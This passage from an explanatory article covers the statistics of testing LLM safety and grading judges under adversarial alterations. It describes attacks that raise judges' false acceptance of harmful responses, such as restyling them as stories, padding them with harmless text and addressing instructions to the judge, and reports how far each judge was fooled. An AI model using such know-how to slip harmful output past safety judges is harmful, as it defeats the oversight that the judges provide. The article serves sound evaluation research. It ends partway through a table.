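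Other alterations pass the test, as the restyled responses of Eiras and colleagues did. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had two people independently check 80 altered responses that had changed a judge's verdict. They disagreed on five, and after they settled these, all 80 still counted as harmful. But by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size, zero changed labels in 80 items is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. A tester who wants to exclude the 3% in the example needs more than 100 items. The sample should also include items on which the verdict stayed the same, since the alteration may have changed the correct label without the judge detecting it.

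The wording of the question matters too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether two texts have the same meaning rather than whether they are similar, because people may call sentences similar when a few changed words have reversed the meaning. For a judge, it is better still to ask for the label itself (which answer is better, or is this text harmful?), because an edit that keeps the meaning can still improve an answer. If the correct label has changed, the tester can relabel the attacked version or remove the item from both runs.

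### A test with near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much can depend on which items people label. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four models, from Google's small Gemma-3-1B to Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, using five attack methods, one of which repeats the plain request many times. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' ratings, they agreed with them on whether the response was harmful 95% of the time.

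They then checked four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench judge) against these labels on 2,746 responses. Each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right on about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. JailJudge's scores of 0.48 to 0.64, mentioned earlier, are AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B's responses, one for each attack.

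The paper's main finding is that judges in adversarial safety tests do only slightly better than chance. This is fair for the responses in the test, but people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful.

The researchers did this to avoid using up their labelling budget on responses that both judges and people rate as safe. Most attempts fail, and the attack that generates thousands of responses per request produces an enormous number of refusals.

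The paper describes the resulting set as fairly balanced and gives the human labels as 1,437 harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 21.6%. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5. So nearly four in five of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, and the balanced set contains almost all of the harmful responses but only about a quarter of the harmless ones.

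This kind of selection can make a good judge look poor. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and that another judge flagged the remaining 100. A judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 55% of the flagged responses has an overall accuracy of 94.6%, but if it were tested only on the flagged responses, it would look barely better than guessing.

The result for plain requests suggests that selection played a large part. Plain requests have no special wording to distort the response, yet the HarmBench judge did no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to them. The experiment also does not measure an accuracy drop in the sense used here, because the responses to different attacks are different texts, not altered versions of the same ones.

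In radiology, such effects can be large. Doctors may use a heart scan to decide which patients get the definitive test for coronary disease, so the patients who get it are not a fair sample. In one analysis, the scan seemed to detect 98% of diseased patients and clear only 13% of healthy ones. After a statistical correction for the patients who did not get the definitive test, the figures were 65% and 67%.

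### Choosing hard cases without losing the overall figure

A tester can concentrate on difficult items and still estimate overall accuracy if every kind of output has a known chance of being selected. Chang and colleagues did this when they checked how well WildGuard recognises refusals. They drew 1,200 responses from 15 models, taking 40% of them from cases where WildGuard disagreed with another judge. WildGuard was right on 75.8% of the sample. When they weighted each response by the number of similar responses it represented, the estimated overall accuracy rose to 88.0%.

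Weighting can make an estimate depend heavily on a few responses. For two of the 15 models, changing one label would have pushed WildGuard's estimated accuracy below 75%. Weighting also requires labels from every group, so it can't be used for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where nobody labelled any of the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

Chang and colleagues' weighted figures still show that jailbreaks make judging harder. WildGuard's accuracy was about 84% on each of the two jailbreak sources, well above chance but clearly below its 90.5% to 93.6% on the other five. WildGuard also had a narrower task here, since it only had to tell whether the model refused.

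*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses its own results to make two new selections. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% on all 100 according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 53%). ReliableBench may reduce judging errors when people compare attacks on models, but it would be poorly suited to finding a judge's weaknesses. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the paper used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them.

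JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of four judges matched the human label. To check that these are hard for judges in general, the researchers left out each judge in turn and measured its accuracy on the responses that all the others got wrong. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

Low scores on JudgeStressTest therefore don't show how accurate a judge is on ordinary outputs. The set also tends to include mislabelled responses, because good judges will get them "wrong". Anyone using it to rank judges would benefit from having the labels rechecked.

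### Correcting attack success for false alarms

Judge errors also distort claims about how often jailbreaks work. A common rule counts an attack on a request as successful if a judge flags at least one of the model's responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects this figure with the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also call harmful:

corrected attack success = reported attack success × precision

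An attack with 90% reported success and 20% precision has a corrected success rate of 18%, lower than the 30% for a rival with 60% reported success and 50% precision. Similarly, in one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success had the lowest success after correction. This was again the attack that generates thousands of responses.

The correction removes false alarms but cannot add back harmful responses that the judge missed, so, as Gao points out, it helps little with judges that miss a lot. In a second check by Chang and colleagues, on jailbreak prompts only, WildGuard missed very little. It labelled 54.9% of responses as non-refusals with a precision of 52.8%, which gives a corrected rate of 29.0%, compared with the human figure of 29.7%.

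Precision doesn't transfer reliably from one set of responses to another. WildGuard's precision on HarmBench jailbreaks was 60.2% in the first check and 48.4% in the second, which covered many more models. Correcting a reported success rate of 80% for precision would give 48% with the first value and 39% with the second.

The formula also assumes that each successful request has only one flagged response. With 20% precision, one flagged response has a 20% chance of being harmful, but ten independent ones would have an 89% chance of including at least one harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Responses to the same request are unlikely to be independent, though, so the gain from collecting ten would probably be smaller.

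### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to trust a verdict when several judges agree on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, then

concordance = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. Across the 100 requests, the average score did not reliably predict accuracy. On several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

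Agreement is strong evidence only if judges make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimates the panel's worth from the average correlation r between the errors of two judges:

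effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × r]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%.

In Kohli's test, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's usual accuracy but below the 99.99% or so that independent judges would have reached. Unanimity was a weaker sign of correctness in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, perhaps because StrongREJECT had already filtered the responses. Harmless text that misleads one judge may well mislead others, and the filter selects such text.

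Judges can agree with each other and disagree with people for reasons other than shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. It lists similar training as a possible cause, along with unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate the three.

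Some researchers nevertheless use a panel's verdict as the label. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) labels responses as harmful or safe by the majority vote of seven judges. This is risky in a test of degradation if the panel labels the altered text, because an attack that fools most of the panel also makes the label wrong. The test then counts the fooled judges as right and any judge that resisted the attack as wrong.

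## When a measured drop is more than chance

Even when the labels are correct, a measured drop can be partly due to chance, because a test uses a limited number of items and another set of similar items would have given a somewhat different drop. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluations relying on LLM judges typically report a single figure with no interval around it.

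How much chance matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A difference between two systems can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the wider population. A claim that a judge resists an attack is almost always about the wider population, because the judge will be used on inputs outside the test set.

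### Why paired data need a paired interval

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is then roughly how far a test result typically falls from the true value for the pool, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result.

If the clean and attacked runs used two separate sets of n items, the standard error of the drop would be

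√{[clean accuracy × (1 − clean accuracy) + attacked accuracy × (1 − attacked accuracy)] / n}

In the 1,000-pair example, where accuracy falls from 85% to 76%, this gives a drop of 9.0 points, plus or minus 3.45.

But both runs use the same items. A sample with too many hard items lowers both accuracies, and much of that bad luck disappears in the subtraction. Miller's formula shows how much:

variance of the paired difference = variance if the pairing is ignored − 2 × covariance / n

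The covariance is positive if the judge tends to be right on the same items in both runs. With b harmful flips and c lucky flips, the paired interval is

(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

The example has 120 harmful and 30 lucky flips, so the interval is 9.0 ± 2.3 points. A tester who used different items in each run would need about 2,180 per run to get the same precision.

The same two accuracies can give very different intervals, depending on the number of flips.

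| Harmful flips | Lucky flips | Drop | Paired interval | Pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 9.0 points | ± 1.8 | ± 3.45 |
| 120 | 30 | 9.0 points | ± 2.3 | ± 3.45 |
| 240 | 150 | 9.0 points | ± 3.8 | ± 3.45 |

Ignoring the pairing usually makes the interval too wide. In the last row it makes the interval too narrow, because the attack tends to reverse the judge's verdicts, so items the judge got wrong without the attack are more likely than the others to be judged correctly under it.

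### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it because the same 164 programming problems appear in every condition, so the results in two conditions are not independent samples.

The test uses only the flips, because an item that the judge gets right both times or wrong both times adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the attack has no effect on accuracy, each flip is as likely to be from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Under that assumption, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

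Let m be the total number of flips and k the smaller of b and c. The exact p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

There are also two approximate versions, which compare a statistic to the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

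uncorrected statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

corrected statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and introduces one. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 = 0.039. The uncorrected approximation gives 0.020 and the corrected one 0.046. When so few items change between right and wrong, the choice of test version can determine whether a result counts as significant.

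*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 flips and the corrected approximation otherwise. A computer can run the exact test on any realistic number of flips, so the approximations are mainly useful for checking published results by hand.

In the 1,000-pair example, the uncorrected statistic is 90² / 150 = 54 and p is below one in a billion, so chance does not plausibly explain the 9-point drop. Whether a drop of that size is acceptable depends on what the judge is used for.

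McNemar's test can miss an attack that makes a judge erratic. If an attack changed 75 of 1,000 verdicts from right to wrong and another 75 from wrong to right, p would be 1 even though 15% of the verdicts had changed. To detect this, a tester has to compare the flip rate under attack with the flip rate between two clean runs.

### Error bars at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so in principle the same input always gives the same output. Eiras and colleagues ran their four safety judges at temperature zero and gave this as the reason for leaving out error bars.

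That is reasonable if the results describe only those 100 responses. If the outputs never change, it is certain that the HarmBench judge passed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 in a storytelling style. But the paper draws conclusions about how robust the judges are, and 50 other harmful responses would have given different counts.

The paper doesn't report flips, but its published counts limit how many there could have been. The HarmBench judge started with only six false acceptances, so at most six of its verdicts on harmful responses could have flipped from wrong to right. If none did, 12 flipped from right to wrong and p is 0.0005. If all six did, 18 flipped from right to wrong and p is 0.023. The rise in false acceptances is significant at the 5% level in either case and in every case between.

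The size of the rise is much less certain. The measured rise is 24 percentage points, with an interval of about ± 12 if there were no lucky flips and ± 18 if there were six. The true rise could be under 10 points or over 35.

The same calculation works for the other judges.

| Judge | Change to the input | False acceptances out of 50 | Range of exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | Storytelling | 6 to 18 | 0.0005 to 0.023 |
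| HarmBench judge | Harmless text after | 6 to 12 | 0.031 to 0.24 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | Harmless text on both sides | 2 to 14 | 0.0005 to 0.004 |
| ShieldGemma | Storytelling | 25 to 35 | 0.002 to 0.15 |
| WildGuard | Storytelling | 1 to 6 | 0.063 to 0.125 |
| WildGuard | Harmless text on both sides | 1 to 50 | below 0.0001 |

The most dramatic finding, WildGuard's complete failure, is convincing without an error bar, but some of the others need one. ShieldGemma's rise in errors under storytelling is significant only if at most five verdicts changed from wrong to right, and the HarmBench judge's rise with harmless text after the response is significant only if none did. Eiras and colleagues could settle both questions by publishing the paired verdicts.

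WildGuard's rise from one false acceptance to six is not significant by the exact test under any pairing. The pairing closest to significance has five harmful flips and no lucky ones, which gives an exact p-value of 2 / 32 = 0.0625. For the same flips, the uncorrected approximation gives 0.025, and the simple paired interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. With so few flips, the exact test is conservative and the other two methods overstate the evidence. The result is borderline, and resolving it would take more items.

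A test of overall accuracy would have missed the HarmBench judge's problem, because flips that corrected wrong verdicts on safe responses partly offset the flips that made correct verdicts wrong. Even with the fewest flips that fit the data (12 to wrong verdicts and 4 to correct ones), p is 0.077. If false acceptance is the main concern, the tester should test for it separately.

Temperature zero may not guarantee fixed outputs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges through a Google cloud platform at temperature zero, ten times on each input. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons, compared with 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Eiras and colleagues used downloadable models instead of a cloud service, so these rates may not apply to their judges.

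Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the model's randomness. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from the questions, so averaging repeated answers to the same questions can no longer reduce it. In another example, lowering the temperature also changes the average score.

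### How many items a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A common target is 80% power at a 5% significance level. If f is the share of all verdicts that flip and d is the true drop, both as fractions, the number of pairs needed is about

n = [1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²)]² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Miller gives a slightly simpler and more general formula, which also covers repeated runs and produces nearly the same answers.

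| True drop | Pairs needed if 10% of verdicts flip | Pairs needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs, and doubling the flip rate roughly doubles the number needed. The exact test requires somewhat more pairs than these approximations suggest when there are few flips.

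Pairing greatly reduces the number of items needed. To detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, a tester would need about 900 separate items in each run, but only 310 pairs if 10% of verdicts flip. The flip rate can't be read from published accuracy figures, but a pilot test can estimate it. Without a pilot, it is safer to plan for a high rate.

With 50 items and a flip rate of 20%, a change must be about 17 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Five flips in the same direction give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031, so the smallest net change that can ever be significant at the 5% level is six items, or 12 points on a set of 50.

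Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example seems to contain an error. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of scores and says that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, which lowers the required number to about 727. A larger benchmark is still better, and 1,000 is a reasonable round number, but the example doesn't show that a benchmark needs that many.

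Official guidance has begun to cover test planning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It says that the number of items affects statistical power, which evaluators can check with a power analysis, but it excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. A draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 does cover analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

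### When no failures appear

When Eiras and colleagues added an instruction addressed to the judge, WildGuard's error rates did not change. If no verdict flipped, the formula for the paired interval gives 0 ± 0, which would mean the tester is certain that the attack never works.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without the test being likely to catch it. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the upper bound:

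r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 items, the exact bound is 5.8% and the approximation gives 6%. So even if the attack failed on all of WildGuard's 50 harmful responses, its true success rate could still be about 1 in 17. It takes about 300 items with no successful attack to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

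The bound applies only to the tested attack and to items like those in the sample. An attacker who tries other wordings may succeed more often.

### Repeating the judge's runs

Running the judge several times on each item reduces the part of the uncertainty that comes from its own randomness. If the tester runs each version K times and averages the scores for each item, Miller's analysis gives

variance of the drop = (variance between items + clean run variance / K + attacked run variance / K) / n

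The variance between items is how much the true drop varies from one item to the next. More runs don't reduce it, so repeating them soon stops helping.

Suppose two runs of the judge in the 1,000-pair example disagree on 5% of the clean items and 5% of the attacked ones, about the rate Ayyagari found for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Items | Runs of each version | Total judgments | Interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
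| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ± 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 | ± 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | ± 1.7 points |

Doubling the number of items narrows the interval more than running the judge five times on each item, and it takes less than half as many judgments. Repeated runs make more sense when new items need expensive human labels, or when the judge's verdicts vary a lot from run to run.

Ayyagari's results support the same conclusion. He ranked ten models on Arena-Hard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and checked which neighbouring models he could reliably tell apart. He couldn't separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs when he accounted only for variation between prompts, three when he accounted only for variation between runs, and six when he accounted for both. He still recommends at least five runs per judge, partly because a tester can't report how erratic a judge is without repeating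 some of its judgments.

When a judge is run five times on each of 1,000 items, the tester should average the five runs for each item and calculate the interval from the 1,000 averages. Treating the 5,000 verdicts as independent pairs would make the interval far too narrow, because repeated runs on the same item are not independent. The tester could instead take the majority verdict for each item and use McNemar's test, but the result would then describe a judge that votes five times, which may be more reliable than the judge in use.

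### Several attacked versions of one item

The same problem arises when a tester attacks each item in several ways. In reWordBench, for example, one chat pair can appear in up to 19 altered versions. Results from versions of the same item are not independent, because some items are easier to attack than others and because the versions share a clean verdict. If the judge got the clean item wrong by chance, that error affects the measured drop for every version.

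A rough guide to the loss of information is the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges:

effective number of items = number of attacked verdicts / [1 + (versions per item − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between the drops for two versions of the same item. With 100 items, ten versions of each and r = 0.3, the 1,000 attacked verdicts give about as much information as 270 independent ones. If all ten versions of an item always gave the same result, the 1,000 verdicts would give only as much information as 100.

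Miller calculated standard errors on real benchmarks with and without this correction. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in many languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it was three times the naive one, so an interval that ignored the grouping would have been a third as wide as it should be.

A simple way to handle this is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the tester's own data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples at the level that matches the design of the test, keeping paired results together. For attacked versions, the steps are:

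1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many items as the original.
2. For each item drawn, include its clean verdict and the verdicts on all its attacked versions.
3. Calculate the drop in the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the drops as the interval.

Resampling the versions separately would break up the groups and bring back the error. The same rule applies to the two orders of a pairwise comparison and to many responses to one harmful request.

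This interval applies to new items attacked in the same ways, not to new kinds of attack. A tester who has tried only three attack types can't infer much about a fourth, however many items they use.

Some testers count an item as a failure if any of its attacked versions flips the verdict. This rule suits an attacker who can try many times, but it also counts random errors as failures. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of flipping at random on each version, about 40% of items would fail with ten versions each. A fair control would also run the judge ten times on each clean item.

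Regression models can handle several sources of variation at once. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) describes a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of LLM judges while also answering a study's main question. For a single attack on independent items, McNemar's test and the paired interval are enough.

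### Many comparisons at once

Testing 20 harmless alterations, each at the 5% level, produces one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Three standard corrections reduce this problem. In each, m is now the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result is significant only if p is at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

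Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its limit, the tester stops and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

The third approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. In the usual version, from Benjamini and Hochberg, the tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i / m. The tester then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This finds more real effects but allows some false ones.

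Soumik (2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, shows how these corrections work on LLM judges. The paper has the same main title as Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*. It tested whether changes to the judging procedure made five judges agree more often with people. Each judge saw the same 400 MT-Bench comparisons under every procedure. Testing four procedures against the baseline for each judge gave 20 tests. The "combined" procedure below asks the judge for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, and presents each pair in both orders.

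| Judge and procedure | Verdicts made worse | Verdicts improved | McNemar p | Holm limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 23 | 69 | below 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 17 | 47 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 33 | 62 | 0.004 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both orders | 12 | 31 | 0.006 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
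| Llama 3.3 70B, combined | 27 | 45 | 0.045 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

All five results look significant on their own. Two remain significant after Holm's correction and four after a false discovery rate correction, assuming that none of the tests missing from the paper's McNemar table has a p-value below 0.05.

The abstract says that three results survive Holm's method, because it uses p-values from a mixed-effects regression, which gives 0.0009 instead of 0.004 for the third row. Another passage says two. A third passage, probably left over from an earlier draft, applies the correction to only seven tests and cites a p-value of 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the table gives 0.735. Soumik published the flip counts, so a reader can redo the calculation and see that the two strongest results hold up under either method.

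A correction for multiple tests has to count every test the tester ran. The paper's McNemar table shows nine of the 20 tests, and if Soumik had corrected for only those nine, four results would have remained significant under Holm's method instead of two.

Soumik also warns that a non-significant result means only that 400 comparisons gave no evidence of an effect. Soumik estimates that the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect is 4 to 5 points, assuming 40 to 50 flips. Six of the nine comparisons in the table had more flips than that. GPT-4o had 81 under the combined procedure, which raises the smallest detectable improvement to about 6 points.

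The study also found that judging each pair in both answer orders lowered accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. All three drops remain statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The procedure declares a tie when the two orders disagree, and each of these ties counts as an error because LLMBar pairs always have a better answer.

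Eiras and colleagues' results also involve many comparisons. Four judges and six alterations give 24 tests of false acceptance, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.002. WildGuard's failure under padding easily meets it, but the HarmBench judge's rise in false acceptances under storytelling does so only if at most one verdict flipped from wrong to right.

The choice of correction depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A developer who will reject a judge if any one of 20 attacks causes a significant drop should use Holm's method, because otherwise a sound judge may often fail by chance. A researcher screening hundreds of alterations for a closer look can instead control the false discovery rate and then retest the promising ones on new items.

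## How large a drop matters in practice

A statistically significant drop can be too small to matter. If an attack flips 10% of a judge's verdicts, a test with 100,000 pairs will usually detect a net drop of 0.3 percentage points, which few users would notice. To decide whether a drop matters, a tester has to know what people use the verdicts for and how much error is acceptable for that use.

### Official guidance gives no number

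No standards body, government institute or AI laboratory appears to have published a limit on how far an LLM judge may degrade under attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't say how closely the two should agree. NIST's notice about its draft guidance describes voluntary practices and doesn't give a pass mark.

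The closest thing to a numerical threshold is in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA. It says that no baseline fits all applications and that each organisation should set its own threshold before testing. In one of its case studies, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% of an app's responses to be safe.

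That threshold applies to the app, not the judge that checks it, but the app's score depends on the judge. An app that responds safely 90% of the time would score 95% if the judge passed every safe response and half of the unsafe ones.

### From error rates to a reported score

Suppose a judge marks a system's answers right or wrong, and a developer reports the share marked right. The system's true accuracy is the share that really are right. Lee and colleagues start from a formula that connects the two:

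reported score = true accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

If true accuracy is 60% and the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the reported score is 54% + 4% = 58%. The first term counts right answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass.

Suppose attacks raise the false acceptance rate to 30%. The second term grows to 12% and the reported score to 66%. The 20-point rise in false acceptance adds only 8 points to the score because only 40% of the answers were wrong. The same attack would add more points to a weaker system's score, because more of its answers are wrong.

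| True accuracy | Reported, clean | Reported, attacked | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 48% | 14 points |
| 60% | 58% | 66% | 8 points |
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 2 points |

A tester can use the formula in reverse to get a tolerance margin:

largest acceptable rise in false acceptance = tolerated inflation / (share of wrong answers × share of those that carry an attack)

If 40% of the answers are wrong, all of the wrong answers carry an attack, and 2 points of inflation in measured accuracy is tolerable, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts can rise by 5 points, from 10% to 15%. If only half of the wrong answers carry an attack, the judge's acceptance rate on that half can rise by 10 points.

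This assumes the false rejection rate stays the same. But someone who submits answers to an exam or a benchmark may not know which ones are wrong, and so may alter all of them. If the attack also lowers the false rejection rate from 10% to 5%, more correct answers pass too, and the reported score reaches 69%.

### Correcting the reported score

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges:

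corrected score = (reported score − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

In the clean example, (58 − 10) / 80 gives 60%, the true accuracy.

Testers usually have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. This adds uncertainty. Let R be the reported score, T the corrected score, A the false acceptance rate and F the false rejection rate. If the judge grades n answers, and the calibration set has w wrong answers and r right ones, then

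variance of T = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A)/w + T² × F(1 − F)/r] / (1 − A − F)²

The 95% interval is T plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments, such as adding one success and one failure to each calibration group, to keep the interval reliable in small samples.

With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 right ones, the corrected estimate in the example is 60%, plus or minus 6.5 points. Treating the judge as perfect would give an interval of only plus or minus 3.1 points, centred on the wrong value. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the corrected interval would narrow only to plus or minus 5.3 points, and the tester would need more human labels to narrow it further.

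Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For six models, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to detect 2 points of inflation. Running the judge on the same answers with and without the attack is a better way to measure inflation.

A developer may also get a more precise estimate by leaving out the judge and using the share of right answers in a human-labelled random sample. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that this would be more precise than the correction for all seven judges they examined. If a judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction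 to help.

### Why attacks defeat the correction

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. If the system's true accuracy fell to 40%, the judge's uncorrected estimate would be 42% and the corrected estimate would be 40%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this kind of shift with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

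An attack changes the error rates themselves. In the example, a tester who calibrated on clean answers would correct the attacked score of 66% to

(66 − 10) / (100 − 10 − 10) = 70%

The corrected score is 10 points too high, compared with 6 for the raw score, because the correction divides the 8 points of inflation by 0.8. With the same sample sizes as before, the interval runs from about 63% to 77%, which excludes the true value of 60%.

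Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests considering, has the same weakness. In its basic form, it takes the average gap between human labels and the judge's verdicts in the calibration set and adds it to the reported score. A later version, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled average and adds a weighted share of the difference between the judge's scores on the two sets:

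PPI++ estimate = human score on calibration set + λ × (judge's score on new answers − judge's score on calibration set)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and is about 0.79 in the example. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gets more precision from the same labels than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But precision doesn't help if the calibration data no longer match the answers being judged. The table shows the average estimate each method would give if the tester calibrated it on clean answers with a true accuracy of 60%.

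| Method | No change (truth 60%) | Fewer right answers (truth 40%) | Attack (truth 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
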